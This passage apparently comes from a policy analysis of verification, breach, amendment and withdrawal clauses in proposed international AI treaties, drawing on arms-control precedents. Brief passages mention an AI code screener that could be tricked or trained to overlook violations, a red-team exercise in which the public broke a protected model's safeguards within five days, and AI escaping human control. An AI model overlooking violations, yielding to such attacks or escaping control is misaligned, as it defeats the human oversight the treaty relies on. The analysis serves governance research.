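| National technical means | None | Nobody, but a state can try to hide things | Whatever the sensors record |

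Routine visits work well for verifying a register of chips, because inspectors can check a sample of serial numbers in a day and neither side has to accuse the other of anything. States do use this kind of access. According to Scher and colleagues, START I led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

Continuous presence gives more assurance but is more intrusive. Article VII of MIRI's draft requires it at every declared cluster, through inspectors, cameras, meters or a mix of methods. The INF Treaty offers a less intrusive precedent. For thirteen years, inspectors could stand at the gates of a former missile plant and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, large vehicles as they left, without going inside. Inspectors at the fence of a data centre could similarly check electricity use, network connections and chip deliveries without seeing any code.

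Permanent inspectors at every site would be impractical. If the United States and China each kept two people at 1,000 data centres, they would need 4,000 inspectors, many times the IAEA's whole inspectorate, even without night shifts. The IAEA relies heavily on equipment, including more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. American nuclear plants have resident inspectors, but they work for the American regulator. A foreign resident would get to know staff whom an intelligence service might want to recruit. An AI treaty could reserve resident inspectors for the few dozen largest sites and use cameras, seals and unannounced visits elsewhere.

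### The promise not to interfere with satellites

A state can monitor another by satellite without its consent, but the other state can blind or mislead the satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed this in 1972 in the ABM Treaty on missile defences and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles. In both, each side promised to use its national technical means, such as satellites, in accordance with international law, "not to interfere" with the other side's, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification.

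The INF Treaty of 1987, START I in 1991 and New START in 2010 repeated the first two promises almost unchanged. They dropped the word "deliberate" from the third, so the parties promised not to use concealment measures that impede verification, with exceptions for ordinary practices such as sheltering missiles from the weather. The test-ban treaty of 1996 is open to all states, most of which have no spy satellites, so it permits the use of national technical means without requiring it. It keeps the ban on interference but lets states protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty.

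Scher and colleagues copied the 1972 wording, including "deliberate". The later wording, which omits that word, would work better for AI, because a party would otherwise have to prove why its rival had put a data centre underground. Even an ordinary roof hides chips from satellites, so the clause should also give examples of what it forbids, such as disguising cooling equipment or power lines.

MIRI's definition of national technical means creates a bigger problem because it includes "cyber" and "signals" collection. Since the parties also promise not to interfere with these means, one party could accuse a rival of breaking the agreement by fixing a security hole that the accuser's spies were using to watch a data centre. The reference to international law might defeat the claim, but lawyers disagree about when espionage is lawful. Drafters should protect only sensing from space, international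 airspace or the observing state's own territory.

The INF Treaty also required the Soviet Union to open the roofs of certain missile shelters when the United States asked, up to six times a year, so that satellites could see the launchers. An AI treaty might let one party ask another to switch off the registered chips at a declared site for a few hours while satellites measured the heat from the site's cooling system. If the building stayed hot, undeclared chips could be running inside.

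### A right that no state has used

Satellites can't show what is inside an ordinary-looking warehouse. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lets any party demand an inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither state involved can take part in that decision.

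*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the timetable. After the 12 hours' notice, the inspected state can dispute the boundaries of the site, and may take up to 108 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to admit them, for a total of five days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, and its operator could wipe the records in minutes. Removing the hardware would be much harder, because the chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers weighing about 130 kg each, or more than 160 tonnes in total. A late inspection could therefore still find a secret data centre, but might not establish what the centre had computed.

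During the wait, inspectors under the Convention can log vehicles leaving the site and inspect some of them, but they cannot inspect people or their private cars. This exemption would matter more for AI, because someone could carry a large model's weights out in a pocket. MIRI's draft cuts the wait to 24 hours and lets officials inspect people as well as vehicles. Governments would need to establish legal powers for such searches in advance.

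No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that there had been none since the Convention entered into force in 1997, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) still describes the right to request one as unused.

States have often suspected each other of violations. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of them in the Convention's first five years but never asked for an inspection. In November 2026 the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian forces. It called on the OPCW to identify those responsible but did not propose a challenge inspection as the next step. Governments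 have generally preferred to ask for improvised missions, which the OPCW has carried out in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and elsewhere.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. After a chemical attack there in April 2018, a US-led coalition launched airstrikes within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection under Article IX instead. The OPCW got much further in Syria once the authorities cooperated. Its teams have visited 20 locations since March 2025, at least two of which Syria may have had a duty to declare (OPCW, 2026). In May 2026 they reported dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

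The unused right to demand a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating. Governments may also avoid using it because they fear retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing after revealing what their spies knew. The record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. An AI treaty that relied on challenge inspections to find secret data centres would be using a procedure that nobody has tested against an unwilling state.

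It also matters who can start the process. OPCW staff cannot begin an investigation themselves, according to the organisation's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). MIRI's draft allows its council to propose an inspection after its technical body has analysed the evidence, so a small country would not have to accuse a powerful one. But the council must then approve the inspection by consensus. If the United States suspected a site in China, China could lawfully block the inspection, and vice versa. The inspected state must also approve the individual inspectors.

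Copying the Convention's voting rule would not solve this, because with the accuser and the accused both barred from voting, a council of two would have nobody to decide. The two countries would need an automatic right to inspect, with a yearly limit, for example: "Each Council member may inspect up to ten sites a year in the territory of the other without stating a reason." A fixed allowance makes inspections routine, so neither government has to make a public accusation. Both would probably resist extending this right to undeclared military buildings, but they could start with declared sites and their surroundings.

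MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If one of 2,000 possible buildings in a country held a secret cluster, 20 random visits would have a 1% chance of finding it. The inspections would therefore depend on good intelligence about which sites to visit.

Inspections would also depend on paperwork. As of May 2025, 51 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had not named airports or other entry points for inspectors, and 107 had not provided radio frequencies for them to use, according to OPCW. An AI treaty should require parties to arrange visas, entry points and lists of approved inspectors before it takes effect, because a team that waits a week for visas can't carry out a 24-hour inspection.

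### Protecting secrets without hiding violations

The Chemical Weapons Convention introduced managed access so that a state could open its most sensitive sites without revealing everything in them. The inspected state can remove papers, cover equipment, or let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. It can limit sample analysis to testing whether certain chemicals are present. But it must make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate that whatever it shields has nothing to do with the suspected breach.

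The test-ban treaty repeats much of this, including the right to cover sensitive equipment. It limits radiation measurements to what the inspection needs, and lets the inspected state restrict access to areas of up to four square kilometres each. Under the Model Additional Protocol's shorter clause, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build nuclear weapons, but the arrangements must still let the IAEA establish that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the location. All three texts let a state hide an object or a document, but still require it to help answer the inspectors' question.

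A data centre has several kinds of secret, and they need different protection.

| Secret | What a leak could reveal | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A complete copy of the model | Compare weights on site and report only whether they match |
| Training methods | Techniques that would help a rival catch up | Have software read the code and report only suspected breaches |
| Customer data | Medical, financial or personal records | Show inspectors totals for each job, and log any closer look |
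| Military work | The purpose and timing of secret projects | Measure power and network traffic from outside the room |

MIRI's draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a training facility. This rule should protect the weights, which are too large to memorise, but an inspector could remember a useful training technique after reading it once. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that even a technical lead of a few months could be important. It would be safer if no foreign inspector read the code at all.

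*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an AI could screen code, experiment logs and research documents and report to inspectors only what bears on compliance, such as a program's use of a novel training algorithm. This is similar to the Convention's rule of testing samples only for listed chemicals. But inspectors would need proof that the AI had seen all the code, and that nobody had tricked it or trained it to overlook violations. Until they had that proof, a few human reviewers would still need supervised access.

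Drafters can't copy the Convention's list of protective measures word for word, because it allows the inspected state to log off computers. In a chemical plant this hides a screen, but inspectors visit a data centre to examine the computers themselves, and turning them off could destroy evidence. A clause for AI might read: "From the moment of notification, the inspected Party shall prevent the deletion or alteration of records, stored data and equipment at the site. It may shield information unrelated to compliance, but shall provide other means of resolving the concern."

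The inspectors' equipment is another risk. The Convention gives legal immunity to the papers, samples and approved equipment that its inspectors carry, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. This stops the host from seizing evidence, but at a data centre it could also protect a device holding stolen model weights. The parties could instead examine all equipment together before the inspection and leave it under seal at the site afterwards.

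Secrecy rules should also be as binding as the duty to admit inspectors. The Convention puts its rules in a Confidentiality Annex with the same legal force as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. MIRI's draft is inconsistent on secrecy. Under it, inspectors must pass on only what is relevant and the technical body must protect commercial secrets, but that body must also give the US and Chinese governments everything it receives. If an Indian company submitted its training code for approval, both governments could get it. Any filtering should therefore happen at the site, before sensitive information enters the technical body's files.

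### Checking a ban on research

A research ban is the hardest commitment to verify, because the evidence may be a few pages of code or an idea. Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training methods that work outside monitored facilities, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would divide this work into "Controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "Banned" research, which nobody could fund, host, teach or publish. Applied work such as medical diagnosis would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

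Under Article IX, each government would have an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor the employment of those who used to do restricted work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The earlier version, *Research Restriction Verification* from If Anyone Builds It, had an international agency conduct the interviews and also called for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts". The November 2025 text omits that word and allows a researcher's home state to oversee the interview.

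Home-state oversight of interviews would make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to question or recruit a leading engineer alone, but it would also make the engineer less likely to reveal a secret government project. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same disadvantage because its inspectors interview staff in the presence of the inspected state's representatives. Interviews are therefore more likely to expose a company deceiving its government than a government cheating on the treaty.

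Interviewing the technical staff of the top AI companies looks manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 of them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Five teams that each held four interviews a day could see all 5,000 in a year. Covering everyone with relevant knowledge would take far more interviews, since about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics.

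The experiments can also be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of those techniques with less computing capacity than eight H100s, and MIRI would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want a bigger cluster. Inspectors could review training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. This wouldn't stop the secret research, but it would make the results harder to use.

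The June 2026 paper lists 28 possible mechanisms, including sting operations and secure offices where researchers can't bring their phones. It ranks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the best ways to find secret projects, and automated checks as the best way to monitor declared organisations. It also considers international search warrants, which could be approved by a judge appointed with the host country's consent. Companies might accept these more readily than inspections that only governments authorise.

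### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can report a project that satellites would miss. MIRI's Article X protects employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and researchers who report a violation in good faith, along with their families and close associates. It cancels any secrecy agreement that would stop someone from reporting, provides for anonymous reports, treats retaliation as a breach, and requires parties to offer asylum. The NPT and IAEA safeguards have no comparable protection for informants.

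A large secret project is riskier for a government than a small one because more people could report it. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 63% with 100 people but only about 10% with ten. The 1% is an invented figure, and workers on a secret military project would probably be more loyal or more frightened than most.

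Payments might make people more willing to report. The June 2026 paper cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues left payments out of their text because states may see them as bribing citizens to defect. States may object to the asylum clause for the same reason. The United States welcomed Soviet defectors but would not have expected Moscow to agree to this in a treaty. A more realistic clause would require each party to protect people who report to the technical body, and leave asylum to national law.

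### Objections to restricting research

The most practical objection to MIRI's draft is that it is vague. It covers work that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed, but it gives no figures. Ten successive improvements that each cut the computation needed by 10% would cut it by 65% in total, although none would look dramatic alone. The scope of the exemption for applied research is also unclear, since the transformer was introduced in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate languages.

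Under MIRI's proposal, the technical body would interpret the rules, answer researchers' questions and update the categories. The United States handles nuclear secrets in a similar way. Information about weapon design is secret by default, and officials decide what to release. Researchers could also register their plans, so that they would know whether a project was legal before starting it.

This helps, but the head of the technical body could move the boundary with immediate effect for 30 days, so a researcher could find that an experiment had become illegal halfway through. Scher and colleagues also suggest that states might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Severe penalties need clearer definitions than these. A treaty should at least exempt work that a researcher had registered and begun before the rule changed.

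The second objection is that a ban on publishing and teaching would restrict scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict some dangerous knowledge, and that scientists sometimes do so voluntarily. In 1975 biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But those guidelines were voluntary and covered only particular experiments, whereas MIRI's ban could cover much of a commercial field. The ban's legal basis in the United States is uncertain. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on such bans.

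Intrusiveness may be the most serious objection in countries with weak courts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that governments could misuse the mechanisms for surveillance or political repression. A security service that can read researchers' messages to look for illegal algorithms can also look for criticism of the government. The paper's preferred remedy is automated screening that sends only suspected violations to a human. Fewer people would then read private material, but a government that controlled the software could change what it searched for. Whistleblower channels carry much less risk of such misuse.

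If AI systems take over most research, interviews and whistleblowers will become less useful. As the June 2026 paper points out, a secret project would need chips and a capable model but very few people. States may object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of people, but they can only monitor systems they know about, so a research ban would depend on finding hidden chips, which is already the weakest part of verification.

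The best place to start is therefore code that runs on large, declared clusters. MIRI's draft already limits training runs above 10²² FLOP to an approved list of techniques. Inspectors could enforce that rule without monitoring scientists' careers or deciding which ideas people may discuss. A clause limited to this code would let some prohibited progress continue in small laboratories. A government as worried as MIRI would find that unacceptable, but others might agree to it.

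### What negotiators would probably keep

The promise not to interfere with national technical means is the most likely of these clauses to reappear. The United States has signed versions of it for decades, and it requires states to tolerate observation they mostly can't prevent anyway. China has less history with the bilateral treaties, but it signed the test-ban treaty, which contains a version of the promise. Including cyber operations would make the clause much harder to accept.

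Managed access is nearly as likely, because companies and armed forces will insist on it before they admit anyone. Negotiators can reuse the duty to provide other evidence but will have to write new rules on preserving data and checking inspectors' equipment.

A challenge-inspection clause will probably appear in any ambitious treaty because the precedent is well known. The United States and China may well prefer MIRI's consensus rule, which protects each of them from unwanted visits but makes the clause almost useless between them. Routine visits under a yearly quota would provide more evidence and have a better record of use.

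States are likely to agree to protect whistleblowers under their own laws, since the EU and California already protect people who report certain AI violations. They are unlikely to accept an obligation to grant whistleblowers asylum. A general ban on AI research is the clause they are least likely to accept, but they might agree to ban methods designed to evade monitoring, because without that ban they could lose the ability to check compliance with the rest of the treaty.

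## Writing clauses on breaches, revision and exit

A treaty needs rules for who hears the explanation, decides whether to believe it and chooses a response when inspectors find 5,000 undeclared chips or a government refuses to let them in. It also needs rules for changing its terms and for leaving it, because a training limit that suits both sides at first may suit neither of them ten years later.

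### From a suspicion to a finding

Article XI is nearly identical in the two MIRI drafts. A worried government notifies the suspected government, the council and the head of the technical body at the same time. The suspected government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the worried government can take it to the council. The council shares what it knows and can ask the technical body to collect documents and hold closed technical meetings. A challenge inspection is also possible. The council then decides whether there was a violation.

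Scher and colleagues adapted their five-day deadline for explanations from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they think even five may be too long. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, so a secret run could finish before the explanation was due. The council's decision would probably take longer than the explanation, because the drafts set no deadline for it.

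Two additions would help. The first is a duty to pause, for example: "From receipt of the notification, the Requested Party shall suspend the activity in question until it has provided clarification." The parties would have to cap the number of clarification requests each year, or a rival could use them to interrupt lawful work. The second is a duty on the technical body to report its factual findings, such as a count of undeclared chips, to every party before the council discusses whether they show a breach. A council member could still block the verdict, but would find it hard to suppress findings that every party had already seen.

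### Who decides, and who can block the decision

Arms control treaties have given this decision to three kinds of body. The table compares them with the councils in the MIRI drafts.

| Body | Votes needed to find a breach | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral commission, ABM Treaty | Both parties | Either party |
| Executive council, OPCW | Two thirds of 41 members | Any 14 members |
| IAEA board, then UN Security Council | Majority of the board; nine of 15 Security Council members to impose sanctions | Any of the Security Council's five permanent members |
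| If Anyone Builds It draft | Majority of a 15-member council | Half the members |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | Either country |

The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission was a private forum in which American and Soviet officials discussed compliance. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in a part of Siberia where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The commission could not rule against either member, so the dispute continued until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. The Soviet Union then dismantled the radar. The United States had time to wait because the radar was years from completion, but a training run might take a few weeks.

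The OPCW's council can rule against a state that has powerful allies. In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the council voted to condemn Syria and give it 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, with 29 votes in favor and 28 needed. Russia and China voted against but had no veto. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021, four years after the attack, the conference of all the parties imposed a mild penalty by suspending Syria's voting rights.

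The IAEA can report a breach to the Security Council, which can oblige every UN member to impose sanctions. Iran's secret enrichment programme became public in August 2002. The agency's board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. This route could work against a third country that worried both the United States and China, but it would not work against either of them because each has a veto.

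Under MIRI's If Anyone Builds It draft, eight members could find the United States or China in breach, but neither country is likely to join on those terms or obey such a ruling. MIRI's November text has the opposite weakness, because each country can veto a finding against itself.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China dispute that they are valid.

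An AI treaty could use the same method for a milder response: "If the Parties have not resolved a concern within 30 days, the Concerned Party may inspect the site each month until both agree that it is resolved." The inspections could start without a vote, and the suspected state couldn't end them by refusing to agree. Both governments might accept this for declared sites, where they would already admit inspectors.

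### What the other parties may do

States ordinarily respond to a serious breach by ceasing to comply too. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a bilateral treaty allows the other side to suspend or end the treaty. If China trained above the limit, the United States could do the same. This threat should be enough for governments whose main fear is falling behind, provided they detect cheating early. MIRI cannot rely on this threat because it thinks two countries racing to build superintelligence would be the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent. Its drafts therefore provide for stopping the violator.

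If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) gave precedents for most of these steps. Iran accepted additional inspections under the 2015 deal. The Security Council has imposed sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans on North Korea. For the last resort, destroying AI infrastructure, Scher pointed to Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and to the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. He said nobody yet knew how effective the airstrikes had been.

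Article XII of both drafts sets the terms for Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. If there is credible evidence that a party or non-party is building superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement, a state may use these actions against it. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must normally try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first. The state must also publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The article rules out annexation and regime change.

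These safeguards are weaker than they look. A state can act without the council's approval, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Under the November text's consensus rule, the United States or China could block any criticism of its own strike. The duty to try sanctions first does not apply in "time-sensitive situations", which could describe almost any training run that takes days or weeks. Even a secret run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 used, could meet the test for an attack because of the drafts' presumption about unauthorised training. The proportionality rule should prevent a strike in such a case, but the attacking state would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

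### Objections to authorising force

The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Training a model is not an armed attack in any usual sense. MIRI argues in its drafts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone and could arrive quickly. Even if the parties accepted this argument, they could not remove the rights of a country that had not joined, and the Charter prevails over other treaties.

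Scher and colleagues cite the Security Council's powers, Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. The Security Council's powers are lawful, but Article XII allows states to act without the Council's consent. The other cases show that governments sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that such attacks are legal. In 1981 the Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor.

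A strike could also start a war. Iran and Iraq had no nuclear weapons when other states attacked them, but the United States and China both have them.

 

Under Article XII, parties promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative or to retaliate against them. Neither government seems likely to keep that promise after foreign missiles hit its data centres, especially if the evidence against it was a disputed satellite image.

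Scher and colleagues reply that states keep the option of force under any treaty, though treaties usually don't mention it. Writing the option down makes the deterrent clearer and lets the treaty limit how states use force. They also hope the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting. The first point is fair, and a public statement with conditions for stopping would be better than an unexplained attack. But between two nuclear powers, the article would add little to existing deterrence.

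Scher concedes that the proposal's most obvious gap is political will. He notes that the market for the chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion. The AI industry clearly has far more to lose, even though a yearly market and a company's share value aren't directly comparable. Scher and colleagues expect governments to change their minds once they understand the danger, since many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and they propose reaching the full agreement in stages. Their argument explains why a frightened government might sign Article XII, but it gives today's governments little reason to, so a first treaty should leave out the use of force.

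### Changing the text

Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, any party can propose an amendment, but a third of the parties must support discussing it and a single negative vote defeats it. This makes amendment nearly impossible once many states have joined. The November text is too easy to amend, because the United States and China can change it without the other parties' consent.

States can develop a treaty that is hard to amend by adding separate agreements, as they have with the NPT and the Outer Space Treaty, neither of which has ever been amended. An AI treaty could also leave new subjects to separate agreements, and put its thresholds in an annex. An amendment adopted by the two leading powers should bind another party only if that party accepts it, which is the usual rule in treaty law. Otherwise a country that objected could avoid the amendment only by leaving, and the terms for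 leaving MIRI's agreement are severe.

### When to relax a limit

A training limit may become unnecessary if researchers learn to build powerful AI safely. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for precedents in eight treaties or treaty regimes on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defences, the climate and the ozone layer. Some had an end date and all had withdrawal rules, but none had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

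Finke therefore compared seven ways to decide when to raise a compute limit. He graded each on accuracy (whether it would track the real risk), verifiability (whether the parties could tell it had been met), sovereignty (how much freedom it would leave them) and precedent (whether earlier treaties had used it successfully). He ranked accuracy most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

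| Way to relax or end the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
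| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions set later by a new body | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgement, but his reasons for them are useful. A fixed end date is easy to check, but developers who expect the limit to lapse could stockpile chips and start training the day after it does. Someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause incidents on purpose. If a global AI project had to include a particular country before the limit could rise, that country could keep the limit in place by staying out.

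Preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, comes closest to what the parties care about, but it is hard to test. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the limit too soon.

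Scher and colleagues would keep their agreement in force indefinitely, possibly for decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include years of success in solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus on the methods and strong controls on misuse. Finke points out that governments may disagree with an expert panel about which risks matter, so giving the panel the decision could deter them from signing.

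Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed states to study the ozone layer and led to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would impose the limits first and settle the conditions for relaxing them later, so the precedent fits less closely than it seems to. He also gives his preferred option no grade for accuracy, although accuracy is his most important criterion.

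The default also favours whichever party wants the limit to end, since it only has to refuse an extension. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after five years a developer could get from 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, and all the computing power built in the meantime would become available at once. Limits can expire without a replacement, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, did in 2026. The parties had extended it once, in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation two years later. It would be safer to keep the AI limit in force after five years while letting either party leave with notice, or to raise the limit in small steps. A government unsure about having a limit at all might still prefer Finke's version, because it could sign knowing that the commitment would end.

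### How much notice should a departing state give?

Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre. A party that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time its rival was ready.

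The figure assumes that the party notices the construction immediately and that both countries would need the same time to train. A more general version is:

longest useful notice = rival's construction time + rival's training time − own training time − time to notice

Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP and the outsider has 100,000 H100s. Construction takes four months and training takes 9.5 months. A party with a million H100s could do the same run in about a month. Even if that party took two months to notice the construction, it could give 10.5 months' notice and still finish first. At a limit of 10²⁴, the outsider could put 10,000 chips in an existing building and finish three days after switching them on, perhaps before anyone had noticed, in which case no notice period would be short enough. Four months therefore suits only a limit that requires a large new data centre, and Finke acknowledges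 that construction would be quicker at smaller scales. He also says that reliable monitoring of countries outside the agreement could change the answer.

He adds that four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. The figure is therefore not unusual, but this doesn't show that it is right for AI.

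The bigger problem is that notice also protects the states that stay. If the United States left, China would want as much warning as possible. Scher and colleagues require 12 months for this reason, and to give inspectors time to deal with the departing state's chips. A treaty could require 12 months normally, and four if the technical body confirms that a non-party is preparing a run above the limit. The council should not be able to veto that confirmation, or the shorter period would be useless when the parties disagreed.

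Long delays can also outlast a government. Under the Paris Agreement, no state could give notice to leave in the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Huikuri (2023) notes that the United States was out for 107 days before President Biden rejoined. The United States later withdrew again, when the three-year wait no longer applied. AI moves too fast for most governments to accept a three-year wait, but they might accept one year.

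### Sixty years of "extraordinary events"

Withdrawal clauses are pervasive in treaties (Helfer 2005, *Exiting Treaties*). Most of those in arms control derive from the one in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. American negotiators wanted a way out if a country outside the treaty, above all China, began testing. Soviet negotiators thought that any sovereign state could leave anyway. The two sides compromised by letting each party withdraw, "in exercising its national sovereignty", if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had endangered its "supreme interests".

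Later drafters kept this sentence almost word for word and changed the details around it.

| Treaty | Notice | Must the state explain its reasons? | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 months | No | None |
| NPT, 1968 | 3 months | Yes | North Korea, disputed |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Yes | None |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | Yes | United States, 2002 |
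| INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 months | Yes | United States, 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | Yes | None |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Yes | None before it expired |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | Yes | None |
| MIRI drafts, 2025 | 12 months | No | Not in force |

(Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty says three.)

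Few clauses have been reused so closely. Negotiators carried the sentence over from treaties between two superpowers to treaties open to every state, and the countries that negotiated the 2017 nuclear ban used it even though the nuclear powers had stayed away. The wording was easier to reuse because it does not favour any side or depend on any technology. It also lets each state decide for itself whether to leave, which makes a treaty easier to sign. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, it cited the threat of missiles from terrorists and hostile states. Russia objected but had no legal means of stopping the withdrawal.

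MIRI's drafts copy the withdrawal sentence but leave out the duty to give reasons, which most treaties since 1968 have included. Drafters should restore it because a written statement lets the other parties respond during the notice period, and they may be able to deal with the problem that made the state want to leave.

### What North Korea's exit revealed

In early 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites where it suspected undeclared plutonium work. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the notice that June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since only one day of the period remained. It blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution.

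Many governments, including that of the United States, do not accept that North Korea's withdrawal was valid, but the parties have never collectively decided whether it was. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council imposed sanctions under Resolution 1718 only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop the programme.

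Several weaknesses in the clause contributed to this result. North Korea judged for itself whether its reasons were good enough. The NPT had no rule on what happened to a suspended notice of withdrawal, or on nuclear material and equipment that a state had acquired as a member. A treaty on AI could settle the status of suspended notices in one sentence: "A notice of withdrawal that a Party suspends or revokes has no further effect." It could also provide that a notice does not interrupt an inspection already under way.

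Helfer's *Exiting Custom* (2010) explains that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before its withdrawal took effect, and that treaty law expects good faith and reasonable notice. An AI treaty should state expressly that this responsibility continues after withdrawal, because a government caught cheating may otherwise claim that leaving settles the matter.

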